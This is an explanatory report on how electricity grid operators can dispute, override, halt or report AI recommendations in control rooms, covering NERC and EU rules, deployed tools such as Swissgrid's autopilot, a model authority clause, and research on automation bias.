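# Grid operators who dispute automated decisions: protected escalation and post-event audits of AI recommendations

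## Control rooms, automated advice and what an operator can dispute

A grid control room is where system operators monitor the high-voltage electricity network around the clock and direct changes to it. In North America, they need a certificate to do the job. They have relied on software for decades because they cannot observe distant power lines directly. In the last few years, grid companies have added machine learning and language models to that software. Some of the new tools forecast or warn, some recommend actions, and a few act without waiting for human approval.

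An operator who believes an automated tool's advice is wrong must decide, sometimes within minutes, whether to follow it. A protected escalation path gives the operator a defined way to dispute, override, halt or report the system, with safeguards against punishment. A post-event audit then examines whether the advice was sound and what pressure the organisation put on the people who followed or rejected it.

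### Who decides

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the mandatory reliability standards for the high-voltage grid in the United States and much of Canada, and those standards divide the work among several organisations. A transmission operator runs the lines and substations in its area. A balancing authority keeps generation, demand and exchanges with neighbours in balance within its own area, which holds the frequency steady. NERC's *Transmission Operations* standard (TOP-001-6) requires each of them to maintain reliability in its area through its own actions or through operating instructions, which are commands to others to change or preserve the state of equipment. The reliability coordinator ranks above both, and NERC's glossary defines it as the body responsible for real-time reliability across its region, with authority to prevent or mitigate emergencies.

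System operators work in all three kinds of organisation, and one company may hold several of the roles. The California Independent System Operator (California ISO), for instance, runs its own balancing area and is also the reliability coordinator for much of the western United States. In Europe, a single company, called a transmission system operator, usually both runs the lines and does the balancing.

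An organisation that receives an operating instruction from its transmission operator or balancing authority must comply unless the action is physically impossible or would breach safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements, and it must tell the sender if it cannot comply. A software recommendation on a screen is not an operating instruction, so an operator who rejects it is not formally disobeying anyone. But if the operator accepts the recommendation and phones it through to a power plant, the plant has received an instruction from a person and must comply under the same rule. It may not know that software proposed the action. The best time to dispute a recommendation is therefore before the operator issues it as an instruction.

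### From measurement to dispatch

The software at the centre of the room is the energy management system. It collects measurements from substations every few seconds: flows, voltages, and whether each circuit breaker is open or closed. Some readings are noisy, some arrive late and some are simply wrong, so a program called the state estimator looks for the one condition of the whole grid that fits them best. In the usual formulation it chooses the state *x* (the voltage at every point of the network) that minimises

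J(x) = Σ [(zᵢ − hᵢ(x)) / σᵢ]²

where zᵢ is a reading, hᵢ(x) is what that meter would show if the grid were in state *x*, and σᵢ is the meter's typical error. A reading that stays far from its fitted value is probably bad. A breaker that the model wrongly holds to be closed is harder to catch, because the estimator may settle on a picture that is plausible and false.

Contingency analysis starts from that picture and simulates the loss of each important line, transformer and generator in turn to check whether the rest of the grid could carry the load. Engineers call a grid that survives any single loss "N-1 secure". Suppose line A carries 600 megawatts, line B carries 500, and 40% of A's flow would move to B if A failed. Line B would then carry 500 + 0.4 × 600 = 740 megawatts. If B can carry 650 continuously and 720 for fifteen minutes, neither line is overloaded yet, but the operator has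 to act now because losing A would push B past even its short-term limit. The remedy is often redispatch, which means raising the output of some generators and lowering that of others. If redispatch cuts A's flow to 500 and leaves B's unchanged, B would carry 700 after A failed, and the operator would have fifteen minutes to bring it down to 650.

This calculation also shows how an operator can have good grounds for a dispute. The 40% share depends on which other lines are in service. An operator who has just heard by telephone that a crew has opened a parallel line may know, before the model is updated, that the true share is nearer 50%. The same redispatch would then leave B at 750 megawatts after a failure. A tool that showed the redispatch as sufficient would be wrong, and the operator could explain why in one sentence.

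The standards leave room for such knowledge. Each transmission operator must ensure that somebody carries out a real-time assessment at least once every 30 minutes, evaluating present conditions and how a failure would affect them. ReliabilityFirst (2020), one of the regional bodies that enforce NERC's standards, describes this as a human assessment of the output of the state estimator and the contingency analysis, so doubting the software is part of an operator's ordinary work. In case the tools fail completely, NERC (2021) advises organisations to decide in advance when they will switch to an alternate method, with ten or fifteen minutes as examples, and to practise the switch with their neighbours.

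### Limits, ratings and the clock

The fifteen-minute figure for line B is an emergency rating, the loading that a line or transformer can carry for a short, stated time. Such ratings exist because metal takes time to heat, so an overloaded conductor expands and sags over minutes and does no harm if the flow drops soon enough. Exceeding voltage or stability limits can be more dangerous because the grid may collapse before anyone can respond.

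Operators work to a system operating limit, the value at which some part of the grid reaches its most restrictive constraint. A smaller class of these limits, called interconnection reliability operating limits, covers cases where a violation could set off instability or cascading failures across a wide area. Each has its own maximum time, called Tv, which may not exceed 30 minutes, and a transmission operator that stays over the limit for longer than Tv has violated the standard. Where two sources give different values for a system operating limit, NERC requires the transmission operator to use the more limiting one. That rule settles disagreements about a limit's value in advance, but it doesn't help when the dispute is about which of two actions to take.

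Operators have more time to dispute a recommendation when the problem is further ahead. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) reports on two sessions at TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid and a large part of the German one, in which senior and regional operators thought aloud as they worked. Their decisions depended on how much time they had and how predictable the situation was, and situations became more predictable as the time left to act shrank. A day ahead, operators have ample time, but weather forecasts diverge, so they have little firm evidence for an objection. Close to real time, the congestion is obvious but there is little time to act; in the researchers' scenario for an unplanned line outage, the operator gives the optimiser under five minutes. Two sessions at one company are limited evidence,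 but the pattern follows from how forecasts work, and it would be surprising if it didn't hold elsewhere. A procedure for requesting a second opinion may therefore suit day-ahead planning but be useless in real-time operations.

### Four things to disagree with

Forecasts and alarms are the mildest outputs because they change nothing on the grid by themselves. An operator can dispute them by not believing them, or by suspecting that an alarm is missing. A recommendation proposes an action, which takes effect only if a person accepts it. This is true even when the software has prepared the action and will carry it out as soon as somebody approves. But designers can reverse the default so that the action proceeds unless somebody cancels it within a set time, and then an operator who is busy with another alarm has in effect consented. Anyone setting up an escalation path needs to know which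 default a tool has.

The last category is automated actions that happen too fast for a person to approve, which grids have long used. Protective relays disconnect a faulted line in a fraction of a second, and remedial action schemes disconnect generators or customers when they detect a condition that engineers defined in advance. NERC requires transmission operators to monitor the status of these schemes, and a person can do little more than monitor in the moment. The operator can dispute the settings beforehand, take the scheme out of service, or question its behaviour afterwards.

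NERC's November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations uses a coarser division into three modes: active control, co-pilot and decision support. An AI tool that buys balancing power by itself is active control. A tool that proposes ways to relieve an overloaded line and leaves the choice to the operator is a co-pilot, and a forecast of how much energy the grid's batteries will hold in two hours is decision support. These labels are useful for sorting products but less useful for deciding what an operator may do, because "co-pilot" can cover both a proposal that waits indefinitely for an answer and one that takes effect if the operator doesn't respond in time.

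### What is in use

The clearest case of active control is in Switzerland. Swissgrid, the national grid company, has to correct every gap between planned and actual generation or consumption by activating control energy, power it buys from plants at short notice. According to Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, which the company published in February 2026, an AI tool called the Optimizer Autopilot now decides how much control energy the grid needs, picks the cheapest offers and activates them without human approval. The tool went into live operation between January and May 2025.

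The tool began as decision support, and operators hardly used it. They had activated control energy themselves for decades and asked why a machine should do it better. The tool was also time-consuming to use. Swissgrid brought interns into the control centre to help raise the usage rate, and the project manager says the later aim was to make that rate as high as possible. While the tool only advised, each refusal gave some evidence about its quality or usability, and anyone could count the refusals. Now that the tool is fully automated, it no longer needs operators to accept its advice, and they regularly check and categorise its results. Steiner does not describe a procedure for operators to stop the autopilot, though Swissgrid may have one.

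TenneT's GridOptions tool looks up to 24 hours ahead, finds lines that are likely to overload and suggests remedies, such as a different arrangement of connections in a substation. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, call it the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission company. It gives operators a range of options, with evidence for and against each, rather than advice they can only accept or reject. Its designers hope this will reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance on the tool. An operator who dislikes one option can choose another without having to dispute the tool's advice.

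But Koster and colleagues point out that GridOptions gives operators information without accepting any in return, so an operator who knows that a particular substation cannot be reconfigured today has no way to enter that constraint. They propose an interface in which the operator can set such a constraint and have the tool compute again. They propose this to improve collaboration, but it would also leave a record of what the operator objected to and when, which would be useful to an auditor.

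In California, AI reviews maintenance requests, a task further from direct control of the grid. Owners of power plants and transmission lines must ask permission to take equipment out for maintenance, and in the western region that California ISO coordinates, they file more than 500 generation requests and 200 transmission requests a day. Khuhro (2026) reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that a set of AI agents called AI Genie now reviews more than 500 next-day requests each night in under eight minutes, flags anomalies, and answers questions about procedures with citations. Khuhro is an executive at Open Access Technology International (OATI), which sells the tool, and the account reads as promotional.

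California ISO's AI system moved into production quickly. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* (Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, 2025), written for California ISO, described a prototype whose suggestions would stay advisory. Latitude Media reported that in July 2025 grid staff were testing each agent separately because such systems can hallucinate, or produce false statements that look sound. California ISO still called the system a pilot in its 2025 review, but by September 2026 OATI (2026) was advertising it as running in production.

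All these accounts agree that people keep the final decision. Reviewing a day's 700 requests takes about 40 hours of staff time, or some three and a half minutes per request, while the agents spend less than a second on each. A reviewer who starts the morning with a finished report will naturally look first at what it flags, and has no flag to dispute when the software misses an error. At the panel Khuhro describes, part of the answer to a question about missed events was that humans in the loop provide a second line of defence. That holds only if they still look at the requests the software passed, and Khuhro gives no figure for how often they do so or how often they overrule the software.

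*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes two forecasting tools in use, one for the charge held in the state's batteries and one for large flexible loads. They forecast from two hours to a week ahead. The main forecast averages the results of several machine-learning models, and a separate deep-learning model is used for some extreme weather. A tool to detect price errors was still in development. ERCOT's existing rule-based check had missed some errors for more than six months, most of them caused by bad input data. ERCOT also sees a future role for language models in recommending emergency actions such as load shedding, the deliberate cutting of power to some customers, but says adoption has been slow partly because a model's output is hard to explain.

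### What is still on trial

Much of the publicity concerns tools that have not yet been used to run a grid. The National Laboratory of the Rockies, formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, is developing eGridGPT, a language-model assistant for control rooms, and a tool that interprets alarms. Argonne National Laboratory has built a similar research assistant, GridMind. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) lists the obstacles: the grid obeys physical laws while the models produce probable answers, the training data lack extreme events, and confidentiality agreements prevent access to most operating data. Choi also asks whether an AI would have to meet NERC certification, as human operators do.

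PNNL (2026) announced in July that researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) and Amazon Web Services will test AI tools for storms, wildfires and attacks in a simulated control room. The laboratory had set up the wider test programme in May, and one of its advisers said the purpose was to try new tools "without real-world consequences" (PNNL, 2026). The simulated control room would therefore also be a good place for operators to practise disputing AI recommendations, though neither announcement mentions this.

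The July announcement also contains the strongest argument against giving operators a veto over every automated decision. Data centres can change their demand within tens of milliseconds, and Todd Hay, a PNNL researcher, says that humans cannot work at that speed and need automated tools. He also says the tools should give a person the insight to make an informed decision. Both points are reasonable, but an operator cannot make an informed decision in tens of milliseconds. For changes that fast, people have to apply their judgement when they choose the settings beforehand and when they review the event afterwards.

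A dispute may also start outside the control room that uses the AI tool. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes thousands of simulations in which the performance of the whole grid began to decline as researchers increased the number of operators with AI. Those operators chose from a wider range of actions, and neighbouring operators without AI struggled to understand what they were doing. Nobody has reported this effect on a real grid, but the simulations suggest that a neighbouring control room should also be able to question an AI-driven action.

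NERC's 2024 survey predates the production use of both the Swiss autopilot and the Californian agents. It received only 47 responses, so a single answer changes any percentage by about two points. It can serve as a baseline for a later survey, but not as a count of what control rooms run now.

### Contesting, overriding, halting, reporting

These four acts have different effects on the grid and different consequences for the person who takes them. Procedures that group them all as "human oversight" tend to protect none of them well.

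An operator contests an output by saying that it looks wrong and asking for a check. The output may stay in effect in the meantime. Operators need to be allowed to do this when they are unsure. If they must prove a fault before raising it, they will keep quiet about doubtful cases, where a second opinion is most useful. Protection means that a question that turns out to be groundless does not count against the person who asked it.

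An override rejects one recommendation or reverses one automated action while the system keeps running. The operator relies on their own judgement instead of the system's output, and will sometimes be mistaken. Protection has to cover mistaken overrides too, provided the operator acted in good faith on what was known at the time. If an organisation defends only the overrides that turn out right, it gives staff a reason to follow the software whenever they are in doubt. This adds to automation bias, the general tendency to rely too much on automated output.

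Halting takes the system itself out of use, for one function or entirely. This affects the next shift and perhaps neighbouring operators. If the tool is part of an organisation's monitoring or assessment capability, NERC requires the organisation to notify the reliability coordinator and affected neighbours of any unplanned outage of 30 minutes or more. A halt can also have a measurable cost. Swissgrid's autopilot exists partly to choose the cheapest offers, so a manager could calculate the cost of each hour without it, but nobody can calculate the cost of an error that the halt may have prevented. Protection here means the authority to stop the system without first asking a manager, a manual method that staff have practised, and an understanding that whoever halts the system will not be held responsible for the cost.

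After the shift, an operator can report the fault to people who can correct it. The operator then risks retaliation, meaning any formal or informal penalty for disputing the system or raising the concern, even one as slight as a worse shift pattern or a remark in an appraisal. A protected report needs a route around the operator's own line of management, since the manager who would otherwise receive it may have championed the tool.

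All of these protections depend on how a post-event audit judges the operator's decision. Suppose a tool recommends load shedding, the operator refuses, and the lights stay on. The recommendation may have been wrong, or the operator may have been lucky, and the outcome alone doesn't show which. If the reviewers have only the software's log, they will see a time-stamped recommendation and a refusal without reasons. An operator who expects to be judged on that record has little reason to rely on a promise that reasonable overrides won't be punished.

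Operators who follow bad advice can also be blamed. When a company states that its staff retain final authority over every decision, it makes them answerable even for those they made in a few minutes, with a confidently worded recommendation in front of them and a manager who wanted the usage rate to rise. To identify what led to such a decision, an audit has to examine the software and the manager's influence as well as the operator's actions.

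## Written authority to act without permission

System operators need to know beforehand that they have the authority to reject a machine's advice. Organisations usually define an operator's authority in a short document, such as a job description or a signed statement, that lists what the person on shift may do without asking anyone. Grid companies were writing these documents long before control rooms used AI, so readers often have to work out whether the wording covers a disagreement with software.

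### What PER-001 required

NERC's *Operating Personnel Responsibility and Authority* (2005), known as PER-001, was a US standard for about twelve years. Its only requirement was that every transmission operator and balancing authority give its operating personnel the responsibility and authority to take real-time actions to keep the grid stable and reliable.

A company had to document four things to show that it complied. Each operating position needed a job description that clearly stated its responsibilities and authority. Operators had to have ready access to that description in the control room, and it had to make them responsible for complying with NERC's standards. Written operating procedures had to give operators the authority to take or direct timely action in normal and emergency conditions. That included cutting off customers entitled to uninterrupted supply (shedding firm load)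 to prevent or relieve a limit violation. Operators could do this without approval from anyone higher in the company.

Load shedding is a good test of authority because few control room actions do more visible harm. An operator who is allowed to black out part of a city without asking can presumably also reject a recommended redispatch.

PER-001 also had a sensible method of inspection. Companies certified their own compliance every year, and every three years reviewers visited to read the documents and interview the operators. A company was placed in the most serious of the four levels of non-compliance if it had none of the documents, or if the interviews showed that its operators lacked the required authority, so good paperwork alone was not enough. Anyone checking a control room today can likewise ask a night-shift operator what they would do if they thought the software was wrong and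 couldn't reach a manager.

### Why the United States retired it

NERC's drafting teams wanted to delete the requirement. They gave their reasons in *Project 2007-03 Real-time Operations* (2011) and repeated them in *Project 2014-03* (2014), where they called the requirement "superfluous". The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves NERC's standards, had already ruled that a reliability coordinator's authority to issue directives comes from the standards that oblige others to comply. The drafters applied the same reasoning to transmission operators and balancing authorities. They also wrote, about a similar rule for reliability coordinators, that decision-making authority is inherent in a duty to act.

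This reasoning works for authority over other companies. FERC was responding to a point from Avista, a utility, about whether reliability coordinators needed contracts before they could direct anyone, and it said they no longer did. But PER-001 covered the relationship between an employer and the person on shift. A company can have a duty to act and still expect its operators to phone a director before they cut load. If the call takes too long, the company may violate a standard, but the operator has no document that permits them to skip the call.

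FERC's *Monitoring System Conditions* (2013) proposed to send back most of the first package of changes, mainly because of how NERC had treated operating limits and the coordination of outages. NERC revised those parts and filed again in March 2015, with PER-001 still on the list for retirement. FERC approved the new package that November in Order No. 817, published in the Federal Register as *Transmission Operations Reliability Standards and Interconnection Reliability Operations and Coordination Reliability Standards* (2015). Its general reasons were that the new standards reduced redundancy and divided duties more clearly between reliability coordinators and transmission operators. Most of the standards were to take effect at the start of the first calendar quarter twelve months after approval, which was 1 April 2017, counting from the order's effective date in January 2016.

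Alberta took the opposite approach less than five months after FERC's order, when AESO's *Operating Personnel Responsibility and Authority* (2016), a standard for the Alberta Electric System Operator (AESO), took effect. The standard requires AESO to give its operating personnel the authority to "independently direct" real-time actions. A letter, a memo of authority or a job description can serve as evidence. The word "independently" improves on the American text, which had left approval to its fourth measure.

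### What the replacement standards kept

The current standards place a firmer duty on the company. NERC's *Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation for Approval* (2015) describes the duty to act in TOP-001 as explicit, whereas the earlier version only implied it. IRO-001 places the same duty on reliability coordinators. Because some limits carry a deadline of 30 minutes or less, a company that makes its operators wait for permission risks a violation. This probably protects operators' independence in many control rooms, though indirectly.

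TOP-001 still gives one power to system operators themselves. NERC requires transmission operators and balancing authorities to let these staff approve or refuse any planned outage or maintenance that affects control equipment or monitoring and assessment capabilities. If an AI tool counts as one of those capabilities, a system operator could refuse to let a vendor take it down for an update during a storm. The power does not clearly extend to switching off a running tool that gives bad advice. The older wording for reliability coordinators was broader in one respect, because it required the organisation to control its analysis tools, including by approving planned maintenance. The drafters kept the part about planned outages and maintenance and gave that power explicitly to system operators.

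The revision also removed a procedure for disagreements. Under a standard called IRO-016, two reliability coordinators who couldn't agree on whether a problem existed had to re-examine the causes of their disagreement, such as bad data, study results or tools. If there was no time for that, both had to operate as though the problem was real. If they agreed on the problem but not the solution, they had to use the more conservative solution. The replacement still requires coordinators to treat a disputed emergency as real, but the coordinator who identified it draws up the plan and the others follow it. A separate duty to document such disagreements had already lapsed in January 2014. Nobody wrote these rules with AI in mind, but the old text would be a reasonable starting point for a company that needs a procedure for disputes between an operator and a tool.

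### A statement of authority in use

Without PER-001, American companies decide for themselves how to put an operator's authority in writing. California ISO's *Reliability Coordinator Authority* (procedure RC0100, 2025) is a good current example. It covers the operators of RC West, California ISO's reliability coordination service. The statement takes up less than a page, above a signature block for the vice president of system operations.

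The first sentence gives these operators the responsibility and authority to protect reliability by issuing operating instructions, up to and including shedding firm load, in both next-day and real-time operations. California ISO's AI agents review next-day maintenance requests, so an operator who distrusts a report that finds no problems can act before the day begins.

The next sentence removes the need for prior approval from senior staff within RC West and California ISO's management, and it names one post, the Manager of Real-Time Operations. Naming the post is useful because an operator under pressure might otherwise wonder whether a general phrase about management includes the person they report to.

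Under the second paragraph, the organisations that receive the instructions have committed to comply except on the grounds that NERC's standards allow. A recipient that can't comply must say so without delay so that the operator can try something else. The last paragraph repeats the authority over planned outages and maintenance for RC West's telecommunication, monitoring and analysis capabilities.

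Under RC0100, an operator needs nobody's approval to issue an instruction, so it clearly allows an instruction that contradicts an automated recommendation. It is less clear whether it covers a decision not to act. If a tool recommends shedding load and the operator declines, the operator is relying on a power to act to justify not acting. RC0100 also has no provision for reversing an automated action or for an unplanned halt. An operator might infer both from the general authority to protect reliability, but would have to do so during an emergency.

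The version history shows how a reorganisation can affect such a document. In October 2023 managers of real-time operations took on administrative oversight of the reliability coordinator's operators. California ISO revised the statement to reflect this and recorded that the managers would continue to respect the operators' independence in issuing instructions. A working group and an oversight committee reviewed the change. In June 2025 California ISO deleted the last sentence of the first paragraph because a reorganisation had made it obsolete. The history doesn't quote the deleted sentence, but it was very probably the assurance of independence. The rule against prior approval stayed in the statement, so the deletion may have had little effect on the operators.

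California ISO evidently recognised in 2023 that a new reporting line could weaken an operator's independence even if the operator's written authority stayed the same. A new AI tool can have a similar effect, particularly if the manager who oversees the operators is also responsible for adopting the tool. RC0100 requires a review at least once every three years, but California ISO's AI agents went from prototype to production in less time, so introducing a tool should trigger a separate review.

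### Refusing another organisation's instruction

RC0100 covers what operators may do on their own initiative. An operator has much less freedom when another organisation issues an instruction, even if the operator suspects that faulty software produced it. NERC's IRO-001 lets recipients refuse only if compliance is physically impossible or would conflict with safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements, the same grounds as in TOP-001.

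Believing that the software behind an instruction is wrong is not one of those grounds. TOP-001 also requires a company that refuses on one of the last four grounds to be able to produce a copy of the requirement it relied on. A sound engineering objection doesn't qualify unless it connects to such a requirement.

Suppose a transmission operator accepts an AI tool's redispatch and tells a power plant to raise its output by 100 megawatts. If a failed pump limits the increase to 60, the plant operator can decline the other 40 and say why. But if the plant is working normally and the plant operator has heard that a nearby line is out of service and suspects the tool didn't account for it, they have no grounds to refuse. They should mention the line and, if the instruction stands, comply.

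A transmission operator that receives a doubtful instruction may be in a stronger position. TOP-001 prohibits it from exceeding an interconnection reliability operating limit for longer than Tv. If its own analysis shows that an instruction from its balancing authority would keep it over the limit for longer than that, it can arguably cite a regulatory conflict. The objection then concerns the action's effect, whether or not software proposed it.

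Operators have some room to discuss a proposal before it becomes an instruction. The definition of an operating instruction in NERC's petition does not count a discussion of general information or possible options as a command. A recipient can therefore ask whether the sender has checked the tool's inputs without refusing anything. Control rooms could make this easier by having the sender mention that a proposal came from an AI tool.

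The grounds for refusing an instruction are rightly narrow, because a reliability coordinator sees a wider area than the companies it directs. Its instructions would be of little use in an emergency if each recipient could reopen the analysis. But the operator who sends the instruction is then the last person with a general power to reject the software's proposal, so a vague statement of authority does the most harm when it covers that operator.

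### Authority, a plan and working controls

*NERC Case Notes*, a collection of penalty summaries by the law firm White & Case, describes two enforcement cases from 2011 in which part of the arrangement was missing. Both concern a former requirement to have plans and the capability for manual load shedding in an emergency.

The Louisiana Energy and Power Authority had not authorised its system operators to direct load shedding by its members and transmission operators. The regional auditor rated the violation as severe but the risk to the grid as minimal. The authority's balancing area was small, with a peak load of about 220 megawatts, and the transmission operators would have had to shed load anyway under their own obligations. The authority paid $25,000 for this and three other violations.

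Rochester Public Utilities, by contrast, had given its operators full authority to shed load but never a plan for doing it. They did have a list of critical feeders, the local lines that carry power to customers. The auditor rated the violation moderate in severity and again saw minimal risk, partly because the operators had the authority. It reduced the penalty to zero after the company promised improvements beyond what the rules required, including $68,340 of testing equipment and training.

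The difference in penalties proves little, since one covered several violations and the other reflected Rochester's promises. The risk findings are more informative. In Rochester, the operators' authority counted in the company's favour because operators who are allowed to act can improvise from a list of feeders. In Louisiana, the auditor relied on other organisations to act. If an AI tool runs inside one control room and the operator there lacks the authority to stop it, there may be nobody else who can do so in time.

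During an emergency in Michigan in June 2010, a line exceeded its emergency rating for just over three hours while American Electric Power tried to relieve it by switching. Investigators found that the company should have shed load but, despite having a load-shedding plan, couldn't have done so quickly enough, partly because it lacked remote control in some areas. The company paid $225,000 for ten violations.

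Rochester's gap would recur with an AI tool if operators were allowed to halt the tool but had no manual method to replace it. American Electric Power's would recur if a stop command didn't reach every function. The Michigan case also shows why an operator may hesitate to decline a recommendation to shed load. NERC can penalise a company for waiting too long, so the operator needs a stated right to decline and a record of the reason for declining.

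### The European rules

The European Union's 2017 guideline on electricity transmission system operation, a binding regulation despite its name, makes each grid company, or transmission system operator, responsible for managing violations of security limits on its own grid. Its closest equivalent to a rule on disputed advice covers remedies recommended by regional centres, which study several countries' grids together. The company must evaluate each recommendation, decide whether to carry it out, and explain any refusal to the centre. Later EU law added a stronger category, coordinated actions, which a company must carry out unless they would breach its security limits.

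The procedure for recommendations would suit AI tools well because the recipient only has to consider the recommendation fairly and give a reason for its decision. But the guideline gives that decision to the company, which also chooses who in the control room may make it.

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses the individual operator more directly. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and decide not to use the system in a particular situation. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to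 people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

The two articles work only in combination, because an operator needs both a safe way to stop the system, which the developer supplies, and the company's authority to use it. Article 26 doesn't expressly rule out a requirement to ask a manager first, but a company that imposed one would find it hard to argue that the operator had the necessary authority, at least for decisions that have to be made within minutes.

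All this applies only to high-risk systems. For electricity, the Act lists AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of supply. Its definition of a safety component includes any whose failure endangers people or property, which could cover much grid software. The preamble suggests a narrower reading for infrastructure, limited to systems that directly protect its physical integrity, or people and property, and that it can function without.

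A tool that detects dangerous overloads and recommends load shedding is a strong candidate for the Act's high-risk category under either reading. A tool that looks for price errors almost certainly isn't. TenneT's GridOptions, which suggests remedies for congestion up to a day ahead, falls between the two. The Act also exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only prepare for a human assessment, so vendors have an incentive to describe a recommendation tool that way. A grid company should ask for the vendor's written reasoning. Swissgrid's autopilot operates outside the EU, so the Act doesn't govern its ordinary use in Switzerland.

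As adopted, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed on 2 December 2027 for systems on this list. On that timetable, Articles 14 and 26 do not yet bind grid companies in late 2026. Companies should check the Act's current text before they rely on the later date. They should also check its transitional rules, which generally exempt systems already on the market until their design changes significantly. A control room that is buying a tool now can require the same abilities in the contract.

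### A clause that names AI recommendations

NERC's position on AI in real-time operations is that human operators should have the final input. This is guidance, and a company could satisfy the phrase with an approval button that operators feel unable to leave unpressed. A clause in the company's own statement of authority can be more exact:

> The system operator on shift may take or direct any action needed for reliability, including shedding firm load, without prior approval from any person or software. The operator may reject or change any recommendation from an AI or other automated system, reverse the system's actions, and halt it entirely or for one function, using the halt procedure kept at the desk. The operator needs only reasonable doubt about an output, not proof of a fault. Declining to act on a recommendation also counts as using this authority. The operator records the decision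 and a brief reason as soon as conditions allow. This clause does not change the duty to comply with operating instructions from other organisations. The company's policy against retaliation covers every decision made in good faith under this clause, whatever the outcome.

The opening sentence follows PER-001 and RC0100 but adds software, because some control systems won't carry out a command until another program has validated it. Without that addition, an operator who needs no manager's permission could still have to wait for a program. A company that keeps such a check for safety, for instance to stop someone energising a line while a crew is working on it, should list it as an exception.

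The second sentence lists rejecting, reversing and halting separately because an operator authorized to do one can't safely assume authority to do the others. It also refers to a halt procedure, so the company needs a working one with a manual fallback to avoid repeating Rochester's problem.

Reasonable doubt is a deliberately low threshold, because an operator with five minutes can often see that an output conflicts with a telephone report but can't find the bad input that caused it. Some operators will reject good advice as a result. The company can measure this from the recorded reasons and respond with training or a better tool, but it has no record of doubts that operators suppress.

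The sentence about declining to act fills the gap in RC0100. It makes clear that a refusal is a decision the operator has the right to make, but it doesn't excuse ignoring a real overload, because the duty to maintain reliability remains. The record can be one line, written after the action so that it doesn't delay an urgent step.

An operator may overrule the company's own software on reasonable doubt, but can refuse a reliability coordinator's instruction only on the grounds in IRO-001. The sentence on other organisations' instructions makes this difference clear, because an operator who misunderstood it could put the company in violation.

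The last sentence is there because authority to act does not by itself bar punishment afterwards. PER-001 let operators cut load without asking, but nothing in it stopped a manager from holding the decision against them at the next appraisal. The clause can only refer to a policy that bars such punishment, and the company has to write that policy separately.

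## Why operators follow advice they doubt

Operators with written authority to reject bad advice do not need to ask permission, but they may still not notice that the advice is wrong, or may suspect it and wait for somebody else to agree. Psychologists have studied such behaviour since the 1990s, mostly with students and pilots. Very little of their evidence comes from electricity grids, and the only experiment described below that tested an AI recommender in a realistic grid control room had one participant. Records of real grid emergencies fill part of the gap, but they mainly describe what companies did and seldom explain why.

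### The cockpit experiments

The classic experiments on automation bias used a simple flight simulator. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on work with Kathleen Mosier and others, describes one with 80 students. The students steered, watched four gauges and followed their position on a map through 100 events that needed a response. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers warned this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

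The aid gave no alert for six events. Students who had the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. Psychologists call it an omission error when people fail to notice a problem because the automation didn't alert them. The aid also gave six instructions that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students made a commission error each time they followed one, and they followed 3.92 on average, or 65%. Only one student made no commission errors, and nearly a quarter followed all six wrong instructions.

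The students estimated that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they still followed most of its wrong instructions. Believing that a tool makes mistakes evidently doesn't lead people to check its individual instructions. Students who felt that the aid had taken responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

A second experiment, with 144 students, tested several remedies. Adding a second crew member made no difference, nor did displaying the word "Verify" beside every instruction or telling students that they must verify. Students who were taught about automation bias beforehand followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. The second crew member watched the same screen and also had arithmetic problems to do, so a colleague with separate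 information and time to look at it might still help.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system gave a false engine-fire message. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Virtually all of the pilots shut down an engine anyway, then said in a questionnaire that the message alone would not have been enough to justify a shutdown. Grid operators surveyed about whether they would challenge the software may give equally sensible answers, but those answers would be poor evidence of what they do during an emergency.

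### Recent experiments with AI advice

Newer studies have found smaller effects in some settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point with members of the public. Participants made an identification, saw an AI system's recommendation and could then change their answer. The 1,592 members of the public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted incorrect advice.

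That 9% can't be compared directly with the 65% in the flight simulator. The participants had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, which gave them something to compare it with, whereas the students in the simulator were steering continuously and received the aid's advice first. The comparison suggests that an operator who forms a view before opening the recommendation is better able to doubt it. The West Point study also measured only commission errors, so it doesn't show how people respond when an AI fails to announce a problem.

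The effort of correcting a mistake also affects whether operators follow advice they doubt. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer of an AI's errors when doing so took extra work. In a control room, an operator can accept a recommendation with one click but may have to build an alternative plan by hand to reject it.

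It is uncertain how far any of this applies to experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task or knowledge of it. Studies that gave experts a task from their own job found much weaker evidence of bias or none. The survey's explanation is that many participants had no incentive to review the advice properly. System operators have that incentive and know the job, so the figures for students probably overstate how often operators would follow bad advice. But expertise doesn't guarantee that they would reject it, since the pilots who shut down the engine were also experts.

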